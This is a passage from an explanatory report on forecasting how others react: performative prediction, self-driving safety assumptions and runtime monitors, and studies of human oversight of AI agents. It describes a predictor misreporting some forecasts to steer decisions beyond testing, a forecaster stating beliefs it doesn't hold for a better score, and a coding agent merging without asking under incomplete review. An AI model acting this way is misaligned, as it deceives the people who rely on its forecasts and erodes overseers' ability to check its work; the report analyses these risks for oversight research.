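Suppose a health ministry asks a language model whether a wave of infections will overcrowd the hospitals. The model puts the chance at 80% if people behave as before and 20% if they cut their contacts, and it considers the two reactions equally likely. The overall probability is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each reaction is:

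P(overcrowded) = P(overcrowded | cut contacts) × P(cut contacts) + P(overcrowded | as before) × P(as before)

This gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 50%. A model in which behaviour made no difference might also give 50%. The ministry couldn't tell the two models apart from that number, although a campaign to reduce contacts makes sense only if the first model is right.

Forecasting the parts separately also helps explain a failure. If the model had given a 90% chance that people would cut their contacts, its overall forecast of overcrowding would have been 26%. If the hospitals then overcrowded even though people had cut their contacts, the model may have overestimated how much that would help. If people had behaved as before, the forecast of their reaction was wrong. The overall forecast gets a Brier score of 0.55 in both cases, but the forecast of the reaction scores 0.01 if people cut their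 contacts and 0.81 if they didn't. As with a single rejected merge, one epidemic is weak evidence, so the ministry would need to score the parts over many forecasts.

### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when governments compared policies using large statistical models. The models' equations came from past data, such as how much firms had invested under different tax rules. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that these equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect the government to do. When policy changes, so do those expectations, and the old equations may stop holding. A model could therefore forecast the next few quarters well and still be no use for comparing policies.

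One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Governments use such credits to encourage investment during a slump, so they intend them to be temporary, and a firm that expects the credit to expire has a reason to buy now. The standard estimates, however, treated any change in the credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicted. For a credit that constantly comes and goes, the ratio was about 7. He expected the first ratio to be somewhat smaller in practice, because his calculation assumed that firms adjust within a year.

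His remedy was to model the behaviour explicitly. In the tax example, the analyst starts with a firm that compares today's equipment price with the price it expects next year, then works out how the firm's investment depends on the government's rule for granting the credit. The same reasoning applies to a coding agent whose manager approved 95% of its merges while it merged only small changes. If the agent starts to merge everything, the manager may read more closely, and the 95% approval rate would then no longer apply.

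Forecasting how people will respond to a policy rule works only when they understand the rule. Lucas thought nobody could forecast the response to unannounced or deliberately misleading policies, and concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond must take those citizens "into their confidence".

The explicit model can be wrong too. Lucas assumed that firms know how likely the credit is to start and stop. If most firms ignored its expiry, the standard estimate might be closer to the truth. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman discusses a deeper objection by the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon, that the remedy is vulnerable to Lucas's critique. An analyst who compares two rules usually assumes that people expect the current one to last, but people who have seen governments change the rules may allow for further changes.

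The critique still limits current methods. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) accepts that the critique applies to its own procedure, but cites an argument that the public may take a long time to notice a small enough change, so estimates from past data remain usable. Such a delay is more plausible when the public faces a slight change in interest rates than when a manager reviews every merge.

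### Forecasts that change the outcome

People can also react to the forecast itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A version of this happens on Polymarket when a trading agent's order moves the price the agent is trying to predict.

Suppose a city publishes a forecast of how many people will come to its emergency department each Saturday, and some people stay away if the number is high. If the forecast is *F*, the number who come is 100 − *F*/2. A forecast of 100 brings in 50 people. The city refits its model to that result and forecasts 50, so 75 people come. A forecast of 75 then brings in 62.5 on average. Each refit halves the forecast's distance from about 66.7, where forecast and outcome agree.

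With a stronger reaction, the forecasts don't settle when the city keeps refitting. If the number who come is 100 − 1.2*F*, forecast and outcome agree at about 45.5. But a city that starts by forecasting 50 gets 40, then 52, 37.6 and 54.9, moving further from 45.5 each time. Each refit multiplies the distance from that point by the size of the reaction coefficient, so the forecasts settle only if the coefficient's size is below one. Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for models with many parameters.

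If a city adjusted its forecast only a quarter of the way toward each new result, the forecast would still settle at 45.5. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that learn continuously from new data also converge to a stable point, where refitting no longer changes the model.

The city's forecast of 66.7 is exactly right, but it may still have caused harm. Accuracy is measured by comparing the forecast with what happened, not with what would have happened after a different forecast. A third of the people who would have come if the city had forecast zero stayed away, and some of them may have needed treatment. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts the borrower will default. The higher rate makes default more likely, so the prediction helps cause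 the default that appears to confirm it.

A stable point may not be good, even by the forecaster's own measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where refitting settles on the model with the highest average error, when each model is judged on the outcomes it would produce.

When a forecast affects the outcome, a forecaster may be able to improve its expected Brier score by reporting a probability it doesn't believe will be accurate. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference between a stable forecast and the best-scoring one, and the same arithmetic applies to loans. Suppose a group of risky borrowers would default 60% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and every 4 percentage points added to the forecast raise the default rate by 1 point. A forecast of 63.3% would match the default rate it produces and have an average Brier score of 0.232. A forecast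 of 70% would produce a default rate of only 65% but score slightly better, at 0.230, because the higher default rate makes the borrowers' behaviour more predictable.

### Forecasting each reaction separately

Making a separate forecast for each possible response can solve part of the problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid example. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be correct, because a forecast above 50% leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many. But the pair of forecasts "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the policymakers do.

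The pair of forecasts, one for each decision on distancing, stays correct because the forecast affects infections only through that decision. In the hospital example, splitting the forecast by whether people cut their contacts would not be enough if an alarming forecast also led worried people to go to hospital.

When people use forecasts to choose between two actions, they take only one, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that a predictor can influence which action people take by misreporting some of its predictions. For instance, a model that could predict infections accurately only under social distancing might exaggerate the danger of not distancing. If policymakers then imposed distancing, nobody could test the exaggerated forecast.

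### Reactions in language models' written reasons

There seems to be no direct test of whether language-model forecasters state how governments, firms or the public will react, and whether those statements prove correct. The closest evidence comes from *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), which gave several models news reports from before each of 11 turning points in the 2026 Middle East conflict. The models answered 42 questions about what would happen next, with reasons and a probability.

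The models' reasons often included specific reactions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's prediction that countries like Turkey and Hungary would block formal NATO involvement. The day before the United States and Israel struck Iran, GPT-5.4 treated the American military build-up as leverage and reports of progress in talks as a sign that Washington had not given up on diplomacy. Claude reasoned that the build-up had created its own momentum toward war. A reader can trace GPT-5.4's error to an assumption about the American government, which a probability alone would not have revealed.

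Many of the questions were directly about reactions, such as whether Iran would retaliate, so the answers don't show that a model would consider the public's behaviour when asked only about hospital overcrowding. Li and colleagues also looked for patterns in the reasoning rather than scoring each stated reaction. They found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many actors.

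A forecaster can get good marks for its reasoning without mentioning how people will react. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) grades written reasons on five criteria, including the choice of sources and whether the forecast follows from the reasoning, but none covers other people's responses.

Some tests measure reactions indirectly, by asking what effect a policy had. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), language models were right 79.6% of the time on 40 published policy evaluations, but they did badly when the true effect was counter-intuitive. Policies can have surprising effects because people adapt to them, though the benchmark doesn't separate those cases from others.

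*No Note Is an Island* (2026) comes closer to testing reactions. Language models and 12 people familiar with the crowdsourced fact-checking system on Weibo, a Chinese social network, answered 40 questions about how activity on the system changed after new policies. The questions cover only five policy changes, and the possible answers are a rise, a fall or no change, with no explanation required.

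### Testing "what if" questions

A simulation can show what would happen in a case that never occurs in reality. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. They copied a saved game, made one change, such as turning a civilisation's government into a republic, and ran the game forward. They could then score forecasts of what would happen after the change.

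All nine models did better when they knew about the change than they would have by keeping their original forecasts, but they could still be badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.360 on questions about the switch to a republic, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. It scored 0.165 when the question contained an "if" clause that changed nothing, so the conditional wording probably didn't cause the error. Testing only ordinary questions would have missed this error. These were small pilot tests, and the game's civilisations follow fixed rules, so the results are weak evidence of how well models predict human reactions.

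### Forecasts that contradict one another

We can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other without knowing the outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests forecasts against ten logical rules, including the one that combines the two hospital cases into an overall probability. OpenAI's o1-mini broke that rule 45 to 47% of the time by one measure and 63 to 69% by another. An inconsistency counted as a violation only if it was at least as serious as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

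Passing this check is weak evidence of accuracy. A model that answers 50% to every question will pass, and across the models tested, consistency on this check was not reliably linked to accuracy. A related rule was more informative. It requires the chance of two events both happening to equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. By the first measure, violations of this rule correlated with forecast error at 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. The models tested date from 2024, but newer ones still contradict themselves.

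Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances of various stock returns. One model gave two neighbouring ranges 40.0% and 38.3%, which sum to 78.3%, but gave 81.7% to the two combined. Anyone who could bet at those odds could place a set of bets that guarantees a profit, known as a *Dutch book*. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, even though the models differed much less in accuracy.

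GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the prompt included an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Asking all 14 questions about a stock's next-day return in one prompt almost eliminated the contradictions. A ministry could ask for the overall hospital forecast and its parts in one prompt too. But Lei and Cooper found that answers in a list can be less faithful to the data, so the ministry would still need to check the forecasts against outcomes.

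Written reasons can help resolve contradictions between forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a smaller model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts of related events together, using the reasons GPT-5.1 gave for them. This reduced contradictions by 82 to 90% and the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasons, the Brier score fell by only 2.7%, so the reasons contained useful information that the probabilities didn't. The method handles opposites, complete sets of alternatives and events that imply one another. It doesn't yet handle conditional forecasts, so it can't reconcile an overall hospital forecast with the forecasts for each reaction.

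## How can an assumption about others be checked while a system runs?

An assumption monitor compares a system's assumptions about a counterpart with the counterpart's behaviour while the system runs. Forecasts can be tested for consistency in advance, but only the counterpart's behaviour can show whether an assumption about it is right. The monitor needs assumptions that a sensor or a record can contradict, and the developers of self-driving cars have a formal standard for writing them.

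### What developers must assume about other road users

The standard, IEEE 2846-2022, comes from IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards. For each of several common driving situations, it lists the movements of other road users that developers have to set limits for, according to an overview by the working group that wrote it (IEEE, 2022). When a car follows another, developers must assume some maximum rate at which the car ahead will brake. When there is also a vehicle behind, they must assume that its driver will respond within a certain time, brake at no less than a certain rate and accelerate by no more than a certain amount. Google's car relied on a similar assumption in the 2016 bus collision, when it predicted that the bus behind it would yield.

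The limits should cover behaviour that is *reasonably foreseeable*, which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A car could hardly drive down a street if it always allowed for the possibility that a pedestrian on the pavement might leap into the road.

The overview gives the limits as symbols, not numbers, but cites two figures from regulations. German rules let an automated vehicle assume that cars ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and United Nations rules on automated lane keeping treat braking by the system itself as an emergency manoeuvre if it exceeds 5 m/s². The standard sets no pass mark. According to IEEE, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. A separate IEEE document from 2024 gives guidance on choosing and validating the values.

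In *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), Salem, Nolte and colleagues point out that the standard covers only a minimum set of assumptions about movement and leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine them. They give the example of a person about to cross the road near a marked crossing. A developer might reasonably assume that an adult will let the car pass, but a child may believe they have right of way and step out. A limit on pedestrians' walking speed can't represent that difference.

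A monitor can apply the standard by checking every planned path against the assumptions. This can confirm that the plan allows for the car ahead braking at up to 8 m/s², but not that the car will stay within that limit. To check that, the monitor also has to measure what the other car does.

### Limits from traffic data

*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) estimated limits from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen, Germany. A program found situations from the standard in the video and set the limit for each movement to the largest value it measured. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the lead vehicle never braked harder than about 2.0 m/s², a fifth of the German figure. In 73 cases of a cyclist beside a car, the cyclist's highest sideways speed was 0.0 m/s.

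These drivers could surely have braked harder, but they didn't need to on a campus with a 50 km/h speed limit. Even for the same campus, the largest value observed is a poor upper bound. If conditions stay the same, the next case is as likely as any of the first 328 to be the most extreme. It therefore has a 1 in 329 chance of exceeding the bound, and a fleet of cars would meet such cases routinely.

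Published figures can also be too high. The IEEE overview lists a top speed of 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker, which is about as fast as the best sprinters in the world.

### What an assumption costs in metres

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, show how a limit affects driving. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, gives the minimum safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction as

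*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + ρ*a*)² / (2*b*) − *v*₂² / (2*B*)

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind and *v*₂ the speed of the car ahead. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, accelerates by at most *a* during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. *B* is the response assumption, the hardest that the car ahead will brake. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the car ahead covers while it stops.

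Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the car behind has a response time of 0.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and a braking rate of 4 m/s².

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 10 m/s² (the German figure) | 45.4 m |
| No limit | 65.4 m |

Assuming 6 instead of 8 m/s² therefore shortens the following distance by about 8 metres. If the assumption is wrong and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², a car that follows at 32.0 metres and brakes at only 4 m/s² will hit it at about 29 km/h. A monitor could prevent this, because the braking rate of the car ahead can be measured well before contact. The car behind would only have to brake at about 4.7 m/s² instead of 4 after its response time.

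With the Aachen limit of 2.0 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero. The formula isn't strictly valid here, because its derivation assumes the car ahead can brake harder than the one behind. But calculating the two cars' movements directly gives only about 1.5 metres, which would be reckless at 72 km/h.

With no limit on how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as though it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. They prove that a car that responds properly whenever the distance becomes unsafe will never hit the car ahead, provided the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a formal verification of this rule and of a similar one for cars driving toward each other. The proofs assume that drivers stay within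 *B*, so they can't show that drivers will.

### Forecasts that widen after a surprise

A fixed limit treats every driver alike. A robot that watches one person for several seconds can instead adjust its forecast to how predictable that person has been. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a common model of how people choose their movements:

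P(*u* | *x*; β) = exp(β*Q*(*x*, *u*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*x*, *u*′))

Here *x* is the person's position, *u* is a possible movement, and *Q* measures how well that movement serves their presumed goal, such as reaching a door. The sum runs over all possible movements *u*′. When β is large, the model predicts that the person will almost certainly take the best route, and when β is zero, all movements are equally likely under the model.

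Researchers usually interpret β as the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues interpret it as the robot's confidence in its model, because a person who seems irrational may be avoiding something the robot doesn't know about. The robot keeps a probability *b*(β) for each of about ten values of β and updates it after every movement by Bayes' rule:

*b*ₜ₊₁(β) = P(*u*ₜ | *x*ₜ; β) *b*ₜ(β) / Σ P(*u*ₜ | *x*ₜ; β′) *b*ₜ(β′)

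For example, suppose a person can step toward the door (*Q* = 0) or to the left or right (*Q* = −1), and the robot assigns equal probability to β = 3 and β = 0. The probability of a step to the left is 4.5% if β is 3 and 33% if β is 0. If the person steps left, the probability of β = 3 falls from 50% to 12%, and the predicted chance that the next step is toward the door falls from 62% to 40%. The update doesn't show why the person turned, but the robot now leaves more room on both sides.

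To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone crossed the same room. The drone rejected any path on which the estimated chance of collision exceeded 1% at any point. One version updated its confidence, one kept it high (β = 10), and one kept it low (β = 0.05). When people walked straight to a goal that the drone's model included, all three performed about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the model didn't include, the updating version kept further away from them than the other two and reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a goal that the model didn't include, it kept a similar distance but finished several seconds faster.

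The recorded people couldn't react to the drone, and the method assumes that they wouldn't have. That assumption matters little for a small drone that stays out of people's way, but it matters when a car merges into traffic. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a model in which each driver either leads or makes room for the other. While the model fits the other driver's behaviour, the robot's safety system ignores manoeuvres that are very unlikely under the model. When the model stops fitting, the system again guards against anything the other car could physically do.

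In simulated roundabouts, this method reduced the safety system's interventions by about 80% compared with always guarding against the worst case, as long as the other driver behaved as modelled. When the other driver was distracted and ignored the robot, the system intervened almost as often as the worst-case version. Neither version had a collision. Without the confidence update, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs.

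They also tested a version that kept the update but assumed that the other driver would ignore the robot. This version intervened about as often as the worst-case version when the driver did react, because it counted every courteous reaction as a failure of its model. A monitor can therefore raise false alarms if its forecast leaves out the effect of the system's own actions. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses a similar confidence update to adjust a robot's safety guarantees as it moves.

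Early versions were too slow for fast robots or crowds. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) used a graphics processor to update the forecast about 125 times a second for one person and 11 times a second for five. With several people in a room, the forecasts filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious, so the researchers excluded fast movements from the forecasts for anyone standing still. They still observed near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and what people did. The model also didn't account for people changing course because of the robot, which they often did.

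### Counting the evidence against an assumption

A robot may get dozens of observations a second, but a coding agent may get only a few decisions a week from its manager, so a monitor has to learn as much as it can from each one. Suppose the merging agent assumes that its manager approves 95% of its merges. A monitor can compare this with a specific alternative, such as 80%, by updating the odds between the two after every decision. An approval multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and a rejection multiplies them by 0.20/0.05, or 4, so it takes about eight approvals to cancel one rejection. Starting from even odds, two rejections in a row bring the odds to 16 to 1 in favour of 80%, and a third brings them to 64 to 1.

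Taking natural logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, with the evidence measured in units called *nats*. If the true rate is 80%, the expected evidence per decision is

0.8 × ln(0.80/0.95) + 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.05) ≈ 0.14 nats

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so a rough estimate is that the monitor will need 21 decisions on average to reach them. The exact average is closer to 25 because the odds move in jumps and usually overshoot 20.

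If the true rate is 95%, the odds have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 to 1, so the monitor can check them after every decision. With an ordinary significance test, repeated checking would make a false alarm increasingly likely.

Which errors the monitor detects depends on the alternative rate it uses. With the payoffs in the original example, merging is better than asking first only if the approval rate is above 92%. At a true rate of 90%, the agent should ask first, but this monitor's results would usually support the assumption, because approvals at that rate fit the assumed 95% slightly better than the alternative of 80%. A monitor that compared 95% with 90% would detect the error, but only after about 145 decisions. Until then, the agent would lose an average of only 1 point per merge relative to asking first, compared with 6 if the true rate were 80%.

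### Rare, changing and unseen responses

Some responses are too rare to check this way. If a manager's reaction would be disastrous once in 1,000 merges, there is a 37% chance of not seeing it in 1,000 merges, and it takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same argument about fatal crashes. They put the rate for human drivers at about one per million hours of driving, and want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. By their estimate, demonstrating this through driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. For rare and severe responses, assuming a cautious limit on what others may do is more useful than a long record without incidents.

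Counterparts can also change. Suppose a manager approves 95% of merges for the first 100 decisions, then becomes stricter and approves only 80%. By the time of the change, the monitor will have built up about 9.4 nats of evidence for the assumption, so it will need about 89 more decisions to reach odds of 20 to 1 against it. A common remedy is to cap the odds in favour of the assumption at even. The monitor then detects a change about as quickly as a new one would, but it will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing has changed. Fisac and colleagues' robot instead moves its probabilities for β slightly toward equality between observations, so older movements count for less.

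The agent's own choices determine which responses it sees. If it merges without asking, it sees only the objections the manager happens to raise. Suppose the manager would disapprove of 20% of merges but notices only half of those. The record will show objections to 10% of merges, which looks like a 90% approval rate, so the monitor that compares 95% with 80% will probably not raise an alarm. The manager could correct this by reviewing a random tenth of the merges. Collecting 21 reviewed decisions would take about 210 merges, so the agent would make many more merges before anyone discovered the error.

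Simulation is not a reliable way to check assumptions about how others will respond. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a simulator may predict accidents accurately for one driving policy and still be wrong about another, because the new policy may confuse human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't model.

### Promises that depend on an assumption

An *assume-guarantee contract* specifies what a component guarantees and what it assumes about the others for that guarantee to hold. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to research on computer programs that run at the same time, and counts Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as an example. The car behind guarantees that it won't hit the car ahead, assuming the car ahead won't brake harder than *B*. If every road user keeps within the assumed limits and responds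 properly, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' proof implies there will be no collisions.

A contract also makes failures easier to diagnose. If two cars collide, their records can show whether the one ahead exceeded the limit or the one behind failed to brake. A coding agent might promise that no merge will break the program for more than an hour, assuming the manager answers urgent messages within 30 minutes. If the program is down for three hours, the message log can show whether the manager answered in time. A monitor could also warn the agent as soon as 30 minutes passed without an answer, so that the agent could undo the merge itself.

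The promises in a set of contracts must not conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a rule that a car must also speed up when another approaches quickly from behind. If the car ahead braked at the same moment, the car in the middle would have to both accelerate and brake.

Other road users also make assumptions about an automated vehicle. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that IEEE 2846 covers only what other road users may do. They propose measuring how well pedestrians, cyclists and drivers can anticipate the vehicle before they have to commit to a response.

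### Agents that pass separately and fail together

Contracts require someone to choose a convention in advance, and rival developers may not want to reveal how their agents work. Li and colleagues therefore ask whether developers could test their agents separately and still be sure the agents are safe together. In their scheme, a regulator publishes a set of reference agents, called the *seed*, and each developer tests its agent only against the seed.

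Passing such a test isn't enough. Suppose cars travel in a line at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, and all respond in half a second. The reference car brakes at 6 m/s², car A at 8 and car B at 5. Including the distance covered before it responds, A needs 35 metres to stop, the reference car 43.3 and B 50. A and B can each drive safely in front of or behind the reference car. But if B follows A and A makes an emergency stop, A will travel 25 metres after it starts to brake. With the 20-metre gap, B has 45 metres in which to stop and needs 50, so it hits A.

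The theory explains this with *compatible sets*. A set of agents is compatible if no combination of its members, including several copies of one agent, can produce an unacceptable outcome. A compatible set is *maximal* if adding any other agent would make it incompatible. Li and colleagues prove that an agent is safe with the seed exactly when it belongs to at least one maximal set containing the seed. The agents that are safe with the seed are all safe with one another only if there is just one such set. Often there are several, each with its own convention, just as cars can all drive on the left or all on the right.

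An agent is *future-proof* if it can join any compatible set that contains the seed without making that set unsafe. Li and colleagues prove that the future-proof agents are those that belong to every maximal set containing the seed. In the braking example, a future-proof car must brake no harder than the hardest-braking seed car. It must also stop within the distance the slowest-stopping seed car needs, unless it could safely follow even the hardest-braking car that might exist. Car A brakes too hard and car B probably takes too long to stop, so both would fail this stricter test.

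Adding to the seed makes it harder for an agent to be safe with every seed agent, but it can only increase the number of future-proof agents. If the regulator added car A to the seed, A would become future-proof, and B would fail even the simpler test because it can't safely follow A. The larger seed rules out conventions that would conflict with A.

A developer may be unable to tell from tests against the seed whether its agent is future-proof. In the braking example it can, because the smallest gap in each test reveals a car's response time and braking rate. The second example was a simulated warehouse with 256 robot designs, which differed only in which nearby squares had to be clear before a robot moved. Only 38 designs worked safely and without long delays alongside copies of themselves, and no set of compatible designs contained more than five. Robots that yielded to the left collided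 with those that yielded to the right. The tests recorded only whether a collision or delay occurred, so every design that was safe with the seed gave the same result. When the seed left more than one convention open, no sound test based on those results could approve any design. Recording the robots' full paths could provide the missing information.

The guarantee holds only if the regulator defines which outcomes are unacceptable and the tests capture everything that could happen when agents meet. The theory also assumes a fixed range of possible agents. If someone invents a new kind, an agent that was future-proof may no longer be, unless the regulator extends the seed. In most realistic systems, nobody can calculate exactly which agents are future-proof. Li and colleagues leave open how to choose a good seed or design a practical test.

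An approved agent also has to keep behaving as it did in the test. A software update could change how hard a car brakes, and the cars around it couldn't detect the change until it braked. Human drivers also change how they drive, so approval can't replace monitoring on roads they share with automated cars.

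## Do people catch more errors when they can see the assumptions?

A monitor can detect a wrong assumption only after the counterpart has begun to respond. Someone who reads the assumption beforehand could stop a bad plan sooner, if they notice the mistake. At least one controlled study has tested whether showing people an agent's assumptions helps them find its errors, but those assumptions were about the task, not about how anyone would respond.

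### A small direct test

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an AI agent that uses a web browser. The interface lists the agent's steps, with screenshots and summaries.

In the first study, 12 people used the interface as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

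The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people recognised 65% of wrong answers as wrong with the specification, 52% with the cited text and 39% with the flowchart. The comparison is rough because each format was tested on different tasks. People took longest with the specification, at about 525 seconds per answer compared with 390 for the other two.

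For the final study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification and compared it with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants used each interface to judge four answers, two right and two wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when an error was caught | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when an error was caught (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
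| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The reported averages imply that participants caught the same number of errors with either interface, 13 of the 24 wrong answers. Accuracy differed by 2 of 48 judgements because, with the ordinary interface, they also rejected two correct answers.

The new interface may have saved time, but it made people more confident in the errors they missed. Both estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes zero.

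The study also can't isolate the effect of showing the assumptions, because the new interface highlighted evidence, linked each item to the relevant step and put green ticks beside requirements the agent reported as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

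Three participants disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them, but the interface didn't allow it. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues had already built two data-analysis tools with editable assumptions (*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, 2024). One shows the assumptions for each step with its code, and the other shows the assumptions for the whole task with an editable plan.

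### Plans, warnings and activity logs

Some studies of other displays have found larger benefits. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered multiple-choice questions about what a coding agent had done. With a visual summary of the agent's activity, they were right 95% of the time and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the ordinary log. But the questions directed them to particular things, such as the location of an error. An overseer usually has to work out first whether there is an error.

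In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected the output of coding agents, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. When a model assumes how a manager will respond to a change, the missing evidence might be the manager's decisions on similar changes. If the model stated its forecast, a reviewer would at least know which records to look up.

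Warnings can direct attention more precisely. In a study of data-science agents, *MUSE* (2026) compared two interfaces that warned users about possible mistakes with one that didn't. Users completed 90% of tasks with each of the warning interfaces and 50% without warnings. Both warning interfaces used the same detection method, but users fixed an average of 2.8 flagged problems in one and 0.8 in the other. Since the success rates were equal, many of the extra fixes may not have affected the result.

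Showing people a plan may help mainly by preventing errors. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies didn't improve people's ability to correct a problematic action to the same degree once it was visible. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject plans far more often than single steps, which suggests that people look harder at plans. However, Anthropic's figures don't show how many of those rejections were right.

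### Predicted reactions on a windscreen

There doesn't seem to be a controlled test of whether people catch more errors when they see how an AI expects others to respond. The closest studies measured people's opinions of self-driving cars.

In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (2022), Colley, Rädler and colleagues showed 216 people a video of a ride through a busy German city and asked them to imagine that the car was driving itself. Some versions had coloured circles above pedestrians to show whether the system expected them to cross, and arrows to show the predicted paths of other vehicles. People who saw these predictions rated their mental workload at 12.4 out of 20, compared with 9.9 for those who didn't. They also rated the car as worse at recognising pedestrians (4.5 against 5.7 out of 7).

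The lower marks might be an improvement. A real neural network made the pedestrian predictions, so viewers could see some of its mistakes, while people who didn't see the predictions had less evidence for their high marks. Colley and colleagues take the results as a sign that people trust such cars too much. But viewers also found the predictions cluttered, which may have made the car seem less capable. The study also didn't test whether anyone noticed a wrong prediction.

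In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch similar videos twice a day for three days. Participants' trust and perceived safety rose over that time, even though they had mixed reactions to inconsistent pedestrian predictions. The increase could reflect familiarity as easily as a better understanding of when the predictions fail.

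### Showing users a chatbot's picture of them

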